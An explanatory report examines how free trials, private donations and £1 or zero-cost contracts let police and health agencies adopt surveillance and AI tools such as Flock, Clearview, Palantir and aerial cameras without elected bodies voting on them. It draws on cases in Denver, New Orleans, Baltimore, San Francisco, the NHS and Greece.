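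Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, described a similar practice to Parady in July 2025. According to Ives, who took notes, Langley did not know when Denver had last paid, and said Flock would leave cameras up in a city that had not paid recently if it sensed that the city still wanted them. He could recall one city in seven years where the company had taken cameras out. Flock switches cameras off by disconnecting their cellular lines, which it manages.

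A vendor may have ordinary reasons for leaving its equipment in place when a city hasn't paid. Cities pay slowly, as Langley pointed out, and a company that removed its equipment over every late invoice would lose customers. But lawmakers can't end the use of a product by withholding funds if the vendor is willing to give it away. They need the authority to order officials to stop using it.

### Trials for individual officers

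Clearview AI offered free trials to individual police officers without going through their chiefs. Its search engine finds a person from a picture of their face, using billions of photos the company copied from public websites. BuzzFeed News reported in 2021 that employees of about 1,800 US public agencies had run searches by February 2020. The figures came from a confidential source, and many agencies did not answer when reporters asked them to confirm. In many cases, agency leaders had not known that their staff were using the tool, so a council could not have learned about it by questioning them.

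Regulators in other countries investigated police use of Clearview. Sweden's privacy authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in February 2021 because some employees had used Clearview without authorization and the police had processed biometric data unlawfully. In June 2021, Canada's Privacy Commissioner found that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the national force, had broken the Privacy Act, because a government body may not collect personal information from a company that gathered it illegally. The force had at first denied using Clearview, and it disputed that the law required it to check how a vendor got its data. The office of Finland's data protection ombudsman reprimanded the National Police Board the same year, after a unit investigating child sexual abuse had tried the tool.

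These are the only trials described here that an official body has found unlawful. All three findings rest on data protection law, regardless of what the police had paid. The officers may well have meant no harm, since someone trying to identify an abused child has a strong reason to test a tool that might do it. But an individual officer is poorly equipped to judge whether a vendor's database is legal, and a free account lets the officer start searching before a lawyer has reviewed the tool.

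### A vote with almost no warning

Scarsdale, a wealthy village near New York City, did hold a vote before its system went in. Its elected trustees approved a full $2.1 million contract with Flock for plate readers, live cameras and drones, but residents had no real chance to comment. Drop Site News' *Millions in Public Funds, Zero Public Input* reconstructs how the contract passed on April 8, 2025. The agenda for an early-evening work session listed "public safety equipment." The police chief gave a presentation on Flock, and the board then met in private. At the regular meeting that followed, trustees took 35 seconds to add the contract to the agenda and approve it 6–1.

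Officials had been in touch with Flock since January. On March 31 the chief told the company by email that the map of camera locations was approved, eight days before anyone mentioned Flock at a public meeting. The village manager said the police had also arranged demonstrations with Flock's competitors, but a records request for any analysis of alternatives produced only a letter from Flock's chief executive justifying a sole-source award. One resident, a lawyer, argued that the award broke state law and village policy. Drop Site News reports no ruling on that claim.

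The trustees knew roughly what they were buying. They had seen the presentation, and Jeremy Gans, the one who voted no, cited privacy and surveillance. The public lacked notice, because nobody reading "public safety equipment" would have expected drones. Trustees therefore voted without hearing from residents, who objected at meeting after meeting once a local blog reported the decision. In July the mayor announced that the village had failed to get the federal money meant to pay for the system and would take no further steps before a public review in September.

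Lucas County, Ohio, reversed a similar decision. On July 15, 2025, its commissioners approved a four-year, $250,000 contract with Flock without debate, and on July 22 they rescinded it. Drop Site News describes the first vote as an accident, but the commissioner who proposed both motions cited objections to mass surveillance and the cost, which suggests a change of mind instead. The reversal came before deputies had time to depend on the contract, which made it easier than it was for Denver's council after a year of daily use.

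### The case for pilots, and what a real test needs

A city that banned trials would have to rely on vendors' descriptions of their own products, which often lack detail, as the GovAI Coalition's factsheets showed. Even a careful vendor can't know how well its system will work with one city's streets, staff and records. A short trial can reveal a bad product while dropping it is still much cheaper than abandoning a five-year contract. The case for trials is especially strong for AI, which can perform well in a demonstration and poorly in ordinary work.

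The argument only holds if the trial measures something. It also has to outweigh the fact that a surveillance pilot, unlike a trial of office equipment, affects real people from its first day. Drivers in Denver were in the police database whether or not the city called the program a test. According to Ives, audit logs that the police released in July 2025 listed more than 1,400 immigration-related searches since June 2024 that could have reached Denver's cameras. The mayor's office later said it knew of no case in which immigration agents had used the city's data.

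To test a product, a pilot needs a question whose answer could show that the product doesn't work. Denver had plenty of numbers but no clear question. Auto theft fell by 40% in 2024, but the first cameras went up in May, and the mayor's statement did not compare Denver with similar cities that had no cameras. Counts of arrests and recovered cars have the same weakness, because police would have made some of those arrests anyway. A better question would be how much faster, if at all, officers recover stolen cars in districts with cameras than in comparable districts without them.

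The test should also record how often the system raises a false alert and what officers do next. Swoboda and colleagues gave Flock's plate-reading accuracy as 93%, which would mean about 70 misread plates in every 1,000. Few of those would match a wanted car, and Fort Collins officers had to check each plate by eye before acting. But the same presentation reported no false positives or data errors. The police may have meant that no misreading had led to a wrongful stop.

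Without a firm end date, a pilot can carry on past its planned length. In Denver, a test planned for eight months lasted almost two years, through three agreements with the same company. With a firm date, officials switch the system off on that day unless elected members have voted to keep it. Councils can set such limits before a trial begins. Imperial Beach, California, approved a two-month sheriff's pilot of Flock cameras, according to Kurrant's *Imperial Beach Approves Flock Safety ALPR Cameras in Two-Month Sheriff Pilot*. Councils can also end a trial early. In Mountain View, California, the cameras had already been off for three weeks when the council voted unanimously to terminate the contract, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026).

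The trial's results then have to reach the public before the vote. When asked how they measured the cameras' effectiveness, Fort Collins police replied that they would be able to make comparisons "as the time of use expands," although by then they had been searching Flock's network for more than three years. In Denver, Parady's office had trouble getting audit logs from the police, and the logs came out more than two months after the council had voted on the extension. If possible, someone other than the vendor or the department should write up the findings, since both have usually decided by then that they want to continue.

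Not every trial needs this much work, but before a trial of a system that tracks residents or affects their rights, the council should at least know what the trial will measure, when it will stop and what the product will cost afterward. San Diego's contract for Nova already included the later price of $230,000, so the police could have told the council in December 2025, before the free year began.

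## What changes when donors or private groups supply police technology?

A city council may never get to vote on donated police technology, whereas a free trial usually leads to an invoice, which may give the council its first vote. For about six years, New Orleans police used free software from Palantir, a data-analysis company with early funding from the CIA's venture capital firm. Leading members of the city council learned of the arrangement from a reporter.

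Privately funded systems sometimes still come before elected officials. Donors paid for Baltimore's second aerial surveillance program and San Francisco's police investigation center, but both went to a public vote. Whether such programs reached a vote depended partly on local rules on gifts and contracts, and partly on whether officials chose to announce what they were doing.

### New Orleans and Palantir

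Ali Winston's 2018 investigation for The Verge, also published by Type Investigations, gives the fullest account of the deal. James Carville, a Democratic political strategist and paid adviser to Palantir, said the deal was entirely his idea. He said Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, wanted to do some charitable work, and he suggested New Orleans because of its murder rate. They met Mayor Mitch Landrieu, who signed an agreement on February 23, 2012, that gave the city the software for free. Police licenses and support for Palantir's products can cost millions of dollars a year. The software became part of NOLA for Life, Landrieu's murder-reduction program, which private donors helped fund.

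Palantir got access to police databases covering ballistics, gangs, probation and parole, jail phone calls and calls for service. The databases also included cards on which officers recorded their encounters with residents, even those they didn't arrest. Officers filled out more than 70,000 of these cards in 2011 and 2012, after the police chief made them a measure of performance. In January 2013 the city also let Palantir use its account with a LexisNexis service that searches public records, addresses and phone numbers. Winston reports that the company used the city's data to train its crime-forecasting software.

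The software used social network analysis to find links between people, places, cars and weapons across separate databases. An analyst could enter a nickname or part of a license plate and see who was connected to it. The analyst then judged who was most likely to shoot someone or be shot, based on their ties to known attackers and victims. Analysts repeated this for everyone shot in the city from 2011 through 2013 and produced a list of about 3,900 people, roughly 1% of the population.

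Officials used the list to help choose people for "call-ins," meetings where attendees were offered jobs and social services but also threatened with full prosecution for any new crime. Of the 308 people who took part between October 2012 and March 2017, 32 found work through a referral and seven completed vocational training. During 16 months of that period, prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members.

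It isn't clear that any of this reduced violence. Murders fell in the first two years, but the drop did not last. Nicholas Corsaro, a criminologist who evaluated the call-in strategy, found no significant decline in the targeted neighborhoods that coincided with its start. A later review, quoted in The Lens' *Months after end of 'predictive policing' contract* (2018), found a significant early fall in gun violence, which then faded. Neither evaluation could separate the software's effect from that of the meetings and the indictments.

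Palantir and the police disputed parts of Winston's account. Courtney Bowman, a Palantir engineer who works on civil liberties, told the ACLU that the project never used machine learning or AI, that nobody collected social media posts in bulk, and that Palantir itself did not store the data. If so, the predictions came from analysts using a search tool, and calling it "predictive software" overstates what the company supplied. But the police acknowledged building a risk database covering about 1% of residents, which is what a council would most want to know about.

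### How a public program can miss the council

Jason Williams, the council's president, and Susan Guidry, who chaired its criminal justice committee, told Winston they had never heard of the program. Guidry had been in office since 2010, two years before the program began.

Yet the ACLU, which strongly criticized the program, points out that it was not a secret. Palantir and city officials occasionally talked about it, and the ACLU's writer had heard a conference presentation on it. Carville praised it on a San Francisco Bay Area radio station in 2014, and Palantir described it in its 2015 report on its charitable work. But the public presentations that Winston found left out the most sensitive part, the forecasts about individuals.

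A council mostly deals with items that come with a file, a date and a decision to make. A conference talk reaches people who already follow the subject, and none of them has a duty to tell the council about it. Williams explained that the program had not been part of the council's budget decisions or its oversight. Someone at City Hall could have briefed the members, but no procedure required it.

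It is less certain that the council would have voted on a paid contract. The ACLU writes that normal procurement would have required the council's approval, but Type Investigations reports that the council has no authority to approve contracts or policies for the city's police, because New Orleans has a strong-mayor system. If that is right, the gift did not deprive members of a vote, but a paid contract would have appeared in the budget, which could have prompted them to ask about it.

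None of these accounts cites evidence that Landrieu or Palantir chose a gift in order to avoid the council. Landrieu did not answer Winston's requests for comment. Carville called the project a matter of morality, saying that young people were shooting each other and the public was not involved enough. Ronal Serpas, the police chief when the project began, later said the council and the public should have been told.

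The company also stood to gain commercially. In August 2014 a Palantir marketing executive wrote to the Chicago police about its "proven outcomes" in New Orleans, as the company tried to sell them a similar package for about $3 million. Chicago didn't buy it, but New Orleans had given Palantir a customer to cite and a place to develop a product. The New Orleans council had no chance to ask what those benefits were worth.

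Courts may have been unaware of the program too. Several defense lawyers told Winston they had never seen evidence mentioning Palantir, although Serpas said the software had helped identify gang members in major cases. Kentrell Hickerson, who was convicted of racketeering, challenged the verdict on these grounds in March 2018, Type Investigations reports. The district attorney's office replied that the software had played no role in the case.

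The city had extended the agreement three times, and the last extension was due to expire on February 21, 2018, about a week before the story appeared. In March, Landrieu's office announced that it would not renew the agreement and said the police no longer used the technology in their daily work. The publicity may have led to that decision, but the agreement might have lapsed anyway.

The next mayor, LaToya Cantrell, kept a promise not to revive it. But by October, The Lens had obtained documents showing that her administration was quietly planning another list, of about 2,000 people at high risk of gun violence, who were to receive social services instead of police attention. Andrew Papachristos, the criminologist hired to design the list, suggested meeting with residents so that the city would not "repeat Palantir." A member of the mayor's task force replied that a series of meetings sounded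 "VERY time intensive and painful." The task force intended to publish its plan by May 2019, after the work of identifying people had begun.

### Baltimore's two surveillance programs

Baltimore's first program went further than New Orleans's, because the police did not at first tell even the mayor. They did not tell the council or any other elected official either. Linderman (2016), in *Baltimore Police took 1 million surveillance photos of city*, reports that the donor-funded plane began flying in January 2016 and made about 100 flights totaling 314 hours. The reassurance that Lemos and Charles once found in such gifts, that an elected mayor had chosen the project, did not apply in Baltimore.

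The flights stopped on August 7, shortly before Bloomberg Businessweek revealed them. Police Commissioner Kevin Davis defended the plane as a way to police more precisely. He said police used to respond to a rise in violence by stopping everyone who moved, hoping to find a suspect or a witness. That was a serious argument in Baltimore, where the Justice Department had recently reported a pattern of discrimination and abuse by the police. But the police could have made the same argument to the council in January.

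After a public outcry, the city dropped the program, then brought it back more openly. In December 2019, a new commissioner, Michael Harrison, announced a six-month pilot with the same company, Persistent Surveillance Systems. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organization, would pay for it, at an initial cost of about $3.7 million. The police held one of three planned public meetings and replaced the other two with online presentations because of the COVID-19 pandemic. On April 1, 2020, the city's Board of Estimates approved the contract, which required a vote even though the city was spending none of its own money.

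The vote was 3–2. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the majority was the mayor and two of the mayor's appointees. Brandon Scott, the council president, complained that the board had moved the vote up from May 1, to a time when full public meetings were impossible. So the board, which had been bypassed in 2016 through private funding, was never much of a check on a mayor who wanted the program. It did make supporters vote in public, and Scott, who opposed the program, was elected mayor later that year.

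The planes flew from May to October and covered about 90% of the city for an estimated twelve hours on a clear day. Each person appeared as a single pixel. Between 15 and 25 of the company's analysts traced those pixels backward and forward in time from the scenes of murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings. Their reports could show where people had come from, where they went next and whom they met. The company could also combine the images with the city's street cameras and license plate readers to help identify people.

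Baltimore did more than most cities to have outsiders study its pilot. RAND, a research organization, received a grant to evaluate whether the program helped solve crimes, and New York University's Policing Project audited its effect on civil liberties. After the first program, Arnold Ventures had said that it had no position on whether Baltimore should use the technology and was paying to find out.

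The audit found that the program had largely followed its published rules, with some serious exceptions. Harrison had told the Board of Estimates in a letter that the company would delete unanalyzed images after 45 days, but the contract the board approved did not require any deletion. For the first three months the company kept everything, partly because of technical problems. After that, it kept a whole day's images whenever police asked about a crime the planes had captured that day, which happened so often that it kept images from most days.

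The Policing Project's *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research Program* concluded that elected representatives, ideally the City Council, should decide whether to use such a powerful system. Giving the council that decision would have required a change in state law, because Maryland controlled the city's police department. The auditors urged the state legislature to give up that control, at least over surveillance technology.

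Police kept sending the company requests until December 8, 2020, the day the new mayor took office. The Board of Estimates ended the contract in February 2021. By then the police and the company had deleted all but about 14% of the images, which they kept for use in some 200 cases.

A group of community activists had sued before the first flight, and in June 2021 a federal appeals court ruled for them, eight to seven. The majority in the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) held that looking at the data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and required a warrant. Weeks of photographs let police work out where someone lives, works and spends time, even though one photograph of a dot reveals little. The court compared the program to attaching an ankle monitor to every person in the city.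 The dissenting judges faulted the majority for ignoring Baltimore's murder rate and argued that residents of its most violent neighborhoods stood to lose most from the ruling.

The decision did not depend on who had paid. The court was ruling on a request for a preliminary order, so it held only that the activists were likely to win. Still, a vote gives a program democratic consent but cannot make an unconstitutional search legal. The openly approved pilot came closer to being found unlawful than the New Orleans deal, which no elected body had approved.

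### Chris Larsen's gift to San Francisco

San Francisco police need the Board of Supervisors' approval for any donation with a market value above $10,000. In 2025 this rule applied to a donated package worth about $9.4 million for the department's Real Time Investigation Center, where officers watch live video, fly drones and search license plate data.

Most of the package came from the San Francisco Police Community Foundation, a nonprofit that Chris Larsen founded in 2023. Ripple Labs, a cryptocurrency company that Larsen co-founded, supplied the office space.

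| Part of the gift | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Twelve drones and docks, with software | $5.28 million |
| Office space until December 31, 2026 | $2.13 million |
| Video wall | $1.19 million |
| Network, computers, IT services and internet | $0.51 million |
| Parking for police employees | $0.27 million |

The Police Commission, which oversees the department, accepted the package on June 4, 2025. One commissioner told Mission Local (2025) that it was by far the largest one-time donation they had considered. On July 29, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted nine to two to accept the equipment and money (*Resolution No. 388-25*, 2025) and, by the same margin, the office space (*Resolution No. 387-25*, 2025).

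Members therefore knew what they were accepting, but both approvals were retroactive. The sublease for the office had taken effect on May 22, more than two months before the vote. Refusing in July would have meant undoing an arrangement the mayor had already celebrated in public.

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 165-25* (2025) also waived competitive bidding, one of the board's usual controls, for anything the police bought with the foundation's money. The stated reason was that the donor's lease on the free office would last only until the end of 2026, and a normal competition could use up too much of that time. The drones also did not need the separate review that the city's surveillance ordinance would once have required, because a 2024 ballot measure, which Larsen helped to fund, had exempted them.

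City officials had practical reasons to accept the offer. The center's old home, in a building from 1958, had power and internet outages and a leaking ceiling. The police were short of staff, and the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, said in a statement from the San Francisco Mayor's Office that real-time data would free up officers. The police also credited the center with helping in more than 500 arrests. Ripple had already paid for space it no longer used, and the foundation said it wanted to give the police the resources for a "best-in-class" center.

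EFF thought the supervisors should have refused the gift. It argues that policing should depend only on the public, and that a city can be left without support if a billionaire's priorities change. Supporters can answer that elected members considered the gift and accepted it by a wide margin, which is how democratic control is supposed to work. That is a good answer about consent but a weaker one about dependence, because the city has to keep paying for licenses and maintenance on donated equipment or find someone else who will.

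So far the outside funder has been the foundation. In April 2026 it offered another $3 million over three years, on condition that it received the donations it was expecting. The San Francisco Police Department's *Accept and Expend Gift* proposal would allocate $540,000 to two more drone docks and $375,000 to technology to counter other people's drones. The remaining $2.1 million is left open for upgrades, maintenance, software and other investigative equipment, because the department expects the available products to change. Supervisors who approved the proposal would be approving an amount and a general purpose, much as a council does when it accepts a broad federal grant.

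The 2025 resolution had already authorized future gifts of software and equipment from the foundation while the center stayed at its new address, but the department still prepared a new resolution for the supervisors. According to 48 Hills' *Billionaire Chris Larsen gifts more millions to SF's growing surveillance state* (2026), the Police Commission approved the gift on July 15, and the supervisors were due to vote the following week. The same article reports that police had shared a link that left live video from five drones open to anyone on the internet for more than seven months. Approving a gift gave the supervisors no way to catch such a mistake.

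### When a foundation does the buying

Police foundations are private nonprofits that raise money for a police department. In San Francisco, the foundation gave money and equipment to the city, so the city's gift rule applied. A foundation can also buy a service itself and let the police use it. In Los Angeles, the retailer Target gave the police foundation $178,000 to pay for Palantir's services, according to EFF. The foundation held the contract, so the city's procurement rules did not cover it.

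Such an arrangement can avoid public-records requirements as well as a legislative vote. Public-records laws generally cover governments, and police foundations have argued that they are private bodies. The Atlanta Community Press Collective and Lucy Parsons Labs sued Atlanta's police foundation, which pays for a large surveillance network. EFF reports that a Georgia court ruled that the foundation must comply with public-records law for some of what it does and buys on behalf of the police.

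The ruling matters to council members because they often learn about such purchases from journalists, who rely on records. But it covers only some of the foundation's activity, and a request for records usually comes after the purchase. A council that wants to decide beforehand still needs a rule that applies when the police start using a technology, whoever bought it.

Private cameras are even harder to bring before a council. San Francisco's investigation center can use live video from about 15,000 cameras in semi-private networks, which Larsen also helped fund. The city doesn't own these cameras, so it has no equipment to accept as a gift. EFF says police have used them to watch lawful protests.

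### Who controlled each system

Ownership, the power to stop and access to records did not always go together.

| Program | Who ran it | Who could stop it | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 2012–2018 | Police analysts, on Palantir's software | The mayor | Occasional publicity; reporters obtained the documents |
| Baltimore, 2016 | The company flew its own plane for the police | The police | Nothing until the press revealed it; flight logs afterward |
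| Baltimore, 2020 | The company flew the planes, stored the images and traced people | The Board of Estimates; a court could restrict use of the data | The contract and an independent audit |
| San Francisco, since 2025 | The police, in Ripple's sublet office | The city, which could also refuse further gifts | Itemized gifts and recorded votes |

Baltimore's second program was the most private in its operation, with a donor paying for it and a company supplying the planes and analysts. Because of its contract and outside audit, the public still learned more about it than about New Orleans's software, which police ran themselves. The trial court also treated the company as part of the state for constitutional purposes, so police could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by leaving the images on the company's servers.

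A supplier or donor can also withdraw its support. Palantir could presumably have declined another extension, and Larsen's foundation could give nothing next year. If a city has reorganized its police work around a gift, losing it may be as hard to manage as the lock-in that a paid contract creates. San Francisco's free sublease ends on December 31, 2026, while the foundation's latest offer would fund equipment for the center at that address for three years.

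Rules on accepting gifts can be simple. Honolulu's charter authorizes its city council to accept gifts to the city, and council policy requires the council to approve each one. In 2025, when the police there wanted $25,000 from their own community foundation for unbudgeted equipment, the request went to the council as a resolution, *Accepting a Gift of $25,000 to the City*. A similar rule in New Orleans would have put Palantir's software on the city council's agenda in 2012.

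## What happens when a government pays for AI with access to public data?

A company that gives a government free software may want data in return. New Orleans let Palantir work with its police records, and health records can be worth far more. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Data giant given 'emergency' Covid contract had been wooing NHS for months* (2021) valued the National Health Service's patient data at £10 billion a year.

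An agency can also offer the company a place to develop its product in return for AI. The legislature's control over spending does little to limit either kind of exchange. An agency must ask for more money once it has spent its budget, but a hospital can share the same records again.

### Why the contract text matters

British and EU data protection law distinguishes between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data only on the controller's instructions. Suppose a hospital gives patient records to a company whose software predicts bed shortages. A company that is only a processor runs the predictions, then returns or deletes the records. If the contract also lets the company use the records to improve its product, it can train a model on them and sell that model to other hospitals, and deleting the records afterward would not undo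 the training.

Hospital staff would see the same screens in both cases, so a legislator needs the clauses on permitted uses, ownership and deletion to find out which deal the hospital has made. These clauses can be hard to get. Journalists working on Lighthouse Reports' *What is Palantir Doing in Europe?* spent months requesting documents on Palantir's public contracts, and authorities withheld most of them even after appeals.

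### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to share patient data with DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to patients who may have acute kidney injury. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The tech firms getting their hands on NHS patient data* (2020), the deal involved 1.6 million patient records. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, later found that the deal breached the Data Protection Act but did not fine the company.

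In July 2017, the regulator ruled against the hospital. DeepMind was processing the records on the hospital's behalf, so the hospital was responsible for having a lawful reason to share them. Patients would not have expected the hospital to use their records to test an app. The hospital had to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. It could keep using Streams, which it said was getting faster treatment to its most vulnerable patients.

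No emergency rules applied. Parliament had no vote because hospital trusts make their own agreements, and the public learned the scale of the deal only through press reports in 2016. Unlike with most of the deals described so far, a regulator confirmed that this one broke the law. It also shows that an exchange is unlawful if the agency had no right to share the data, even when the company is limited to a processor's role.

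### England's £1 data store

In March 2020, the NHS in England hired Palantir to help build a store of Covid-19 data. The contract was for a three-month trial and cost £1, Tech Monitor reported. US federal agencies later paid similar token prices for AI. Palantir's Foundry software combined data from many sources into dashboards. NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store* says officials could use them to check how many beds or ventilators an area had and to plan their response. That description doesn't show how much difference the system made.

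The pandemic rules mattered more for the data than for the purchase. A minister explained in UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Act* (2020) that public bodies could buy with extreme urgency under regulation 32(2)(c) of the Public Contracts Regulations. But the NHS bought Palantir's software through G-Cloud, an existing framework that lets public bodies buy directly from approved suppliers, so it could probably have signed the same £1 contract in a normal year.

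The store, however, was filled under notices from the health secretary, which set aside the duty of confidence for Covid-19 purposes and required family doctors, local authorities and others to hand over patient information. The notices expired on 30 June 2022. NHS England says those bodies could still lawfully share the information after that but no longer had to.

An NHS blog post announced the project on 28 March 2020 without giving the terms. Foxglove, a legal campaign group, requested the agreements on 3 April under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government missed the deadline of 20 working days, two campaigners wrote in Common Dreams (2020). Members of Parliament also asked, and on 2 June the health minister Nadine Dorries replied that NHS England would publish the contract "in due course," according to Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2020). The government released it three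 days later, when the trial was in its last weeks. The release came hours before the news site openDemocracy was due to sue, according to its article *Under pressure, UK government releases NHS COVID data deals with big tech*.

Dorries told MPs that Palantir processed data only on NHS England's instructions. But as openDemocracy read them, the original contracts gave intellectual property rights to Palantir and Faculty, a British AI company, and let them train their models on NHS data. Government lawyers said a later amendment had solved the problem in Faculty's contract, but they did not release the amendment. openDemocracy's *Fresh concerns over privacy and profit in NHS COVID data deals* reports that Palantir still appears to own what it developed.

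A processor can own its software without having any right to keep the data, so the two descriptions may conflict less than they seem to. openDemocracy was also in a legal dispute with the government. Still, MPs could not check the minister's answer when they received it, because they did not have the contract. They had reason to check, since the blog post had promised that all the data was anonymous, and the government removed that promise after campaigners requested the agreements. The contracts mentioned only pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes but can leave people identifiable.

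### From £1 to £330 million

Palantir's paid work for the NHS grew quickly after the trial.

| Period | Agreement | Price | How the NHS awarded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2020 | Three-month trial | £1 | Through G-Cloud |
| Mid-2020 to December 2020 | Continued use | £250,000 a month | Directly, through G-Cloud |
| December 2020 to December 2022 | Data platform | Up to £23.5 million | Through G-Cloud, after shortlisting suppliers |
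| December 2022 to June 2023 | Extension | £11.5 million | By extending the existing contract |
| June 2023 to June 2024 | Transition to a new platform | £25 million | By a new contract with Palantir |
| From March 2024 | Federated Data Platform | Up to £330 million over seven years | By open competition |

Palantir and the NHS signed the £23.5 million contract on 11 December 2020, and the official notice on Contracts Finder (2020) appeared a week later with a redacted copy. Foxglove's director, Cori Crider, complained in Digital Health's *Palantir awarded £23m deal to continue work on NHS Covid-19 Data Store* (2020) that the government had promised a fair process and then pushed through "another secret contract." openDemocracy sued in February 2021. In response, the government promised not to extend Palantir's contract beyond Covid-19 without consulting the public, according to Business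 & Human Rights Resource Centre's *openDemocracy sues UK govt. over secretive £23m NHS data deal with Palantir*.

The Federated Data Platform links records that hospitals hold in separate systems, so that staff can manage waiting lists, operating theaters and discharges. A consortium led by Palantir won the contract in November 2023. The £25 million transition contract was meant to help the NHS move from Palantir's Foundry software to the new platform, but that platform also runs on Foundry.

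The new contract's limits on data use are much clearer than those of 2020. NHS England's *Contract explainer* says Palantir may not market NHS data, even in anonymous form, or use it to develop products, for example by training an AI model. The NHS owns the data model it commissioned, while Palantir owns Foundry. But according to Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026), the health department first published the contract with most of its pages blanked out, and released more after the group took legal action.

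A supplier that acts strictly as a data processor can still learn a great deal from its work. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the MP Martin Wrigley said Palantir's NHS contract was the first he had seen that covered "know-how," and that all of it belonged to Palantir. Nigel Shadbolt, who chairs the Open Data Institute, told the same hearing that the company would have gained valuable knowledge of how the NHS works. Palantir can use that knowledge with other customers without taking any records.

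The hearing also revealed a mistake in NHS England's data protection assessment, which said that NHS staff could enter one part of the system but did not mention that outside support staff could too. The health minister Preet Kaur Gill apologized but said that all access was temporary, had a legitimate purpose and was recorded. A separate team within NHS England audits those records.

### What Parliament could do in 2026

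The platform contract's initial three-year term ran to March 2027. Ministers could extend the contract, and MPs could question that decision but not make it. MPs debated the platform in April 2026 in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where members cannot call a vote on the topic, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS Federated Data Platform Debate* (2026). The health committee questioned Gill in June. Morning Star's *Health Committee urges government to cut ties with Palantir* (2026) reports that in July the committee urged the government to find another system by the following spring.

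On 16 November the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would run for two more years and end in 2029. The government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027 and expects the search to take 18 months. Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*).

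A minister told MPs in April that the platform could deliver up to £2.4 billion in benefits over time, and Gill told the committee that it had helped 100,000 patients undergo procedures. Ten days before Gill spoke, NHS England added a warning to its published methods that before-and-after comparisons could not show cause and effect. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2026) welcomed the warning and got NHS England to agree to display it more prominently.

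Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, gave the committee an example of how such numbers can mislead. Software can shorten a waiting list by finding people who have died or already had treatment, without necessarily getting anyone else treated sooner. Hennessy thought the platform did help organizations that had relied on spreadsheets. An independent evaluation by Imperial College London should separate the platform's effect from other causes, but its final report is due in 2029, the year the contract ends.

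### Greece's zero-cost agreement

Greece's digital ministry signed an agreement with Palantir on 24 March 2020. The Guardian (2021) reported that the deal cost nothing and gave the company access to large amounts of personal data, and that the government neither entered it in the public procurement system nor carried out a data protection assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which still applied during the pandemic, requires such an assessment when processing is likely to put people at high risk. NHS England produced one for its data store, although openDemocracy questioned whether it had done so before signing the contracts.

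In September the Greek ministry and the company extended the agreement by three months, to 23 December, in a letter from Palantir (2020). Parliament seems not to have known about either document. It learned of the partnership in December, when Palantir issued a press release about a call between its chief executive and the prime minister.

On 10 December, 13 days before the extended agreement was due to end, the MP Maria Apatzidi filed a formal request for documents, *Αίτηση Κατάθεσης Εγγράφων* (2020). Apatzidi asked the minister to give parliament any contracts with Palantir, and wrote that the news had come from publications abroad and that no contract could be found anywhere.

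According to a second text filed in the Hellenic Parliament, the law required the government to post even donations online. The cited law dates from September 2020, so it may not determine what the ministry had to publish in March. The digital-rights group Homo Digitalis (2020) also found nothing on two public registers, and on 17 December it asked the Greek data protection authority to investigate.

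The authority opened an inquiry the next day, according to a European Commission answer published by the European Parliament. The answer does not include the inquiry's outcome. Without a ruling, the missing assessment and register entry can only be called an alleged breach.

The main public account of what the system achieved came from Palantir's press release, which said that officials had begun getting useful information within days and that the prime minister had a dashboard showing the state of the pandemic in real time. The second parliamentary text objected that nobody had told the public about the dashboard, and that it was unclear whether the government's own committee of infectious disease experts could see the data.

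### Did the £1 trial lead to the later contracts?

Ben Coleman, an MP on the health committee, told Gill that Palantir had "lowballed" to get the NHS contract and that customers who accepted such offers were then locked in. The order of events fits that charge, but it would also fit if officials had simply liked the software, or if Palantir would have won the work without a £1 trial.

Palantir was pursuing the NHS before the pandemic. In July 2019 its UK head, Louis Mosley, hosted a dinner for David Prior, the chair of NHS England, who afterward invited Mosley to suggest ways to organize NHS data. Prior saw a demonstration of Palantir's software in San Francisco in January 2020. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism obtained these details from internal documents. They suggest a commercial motive for charging £1, since Palantir already wanted long-term work. But they weaken the argument that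 the trial was decisive, because the company already had access to the people who ran the NHS.

The evidence is better for the contracts that came next. In late 2020 the NHS considered a shortlist of suppliers, but only Palantir could offer to continue without moving the data to new software, according to Digital Health's *NHS seeks supplier to continue Palantir's work on Covid-19 data store*. Two years later the NHS said on Contracts Finder (2023) that it was making the £11.5 million extension because it had not yet been possible to run a new procurement. So Palantir got that money because its system was already in place, not because it had beaten a rival. The same is probably true of the £25 million transition contract.

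The link to the £330 million platform is weaker. NHS England says it ran an open competition lasting more than 15 months, in which several assessors scored the bids against set criteria. Gill said an earlier search had found no British company able to do the work, although Hennessy told the committee that Greater Manchester's own system could match Palantir's for regional planning. By 2023 Palantir had worked with NHS data for more than three years. An NHS insider had warned in May 2020 that the emergency deal would let the company build up knowledge, and such knowledge can help a bidder win even a fair competition. To show that the trial decided the result, a critic would need the scores, the losing bids or evidence that officials wrote the requirements around Foundry, and Coleman cited none of these.

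A free deal doesn't always lead to a paid one either, as New Orleans showed when it let its agreement with Palantir lapse.

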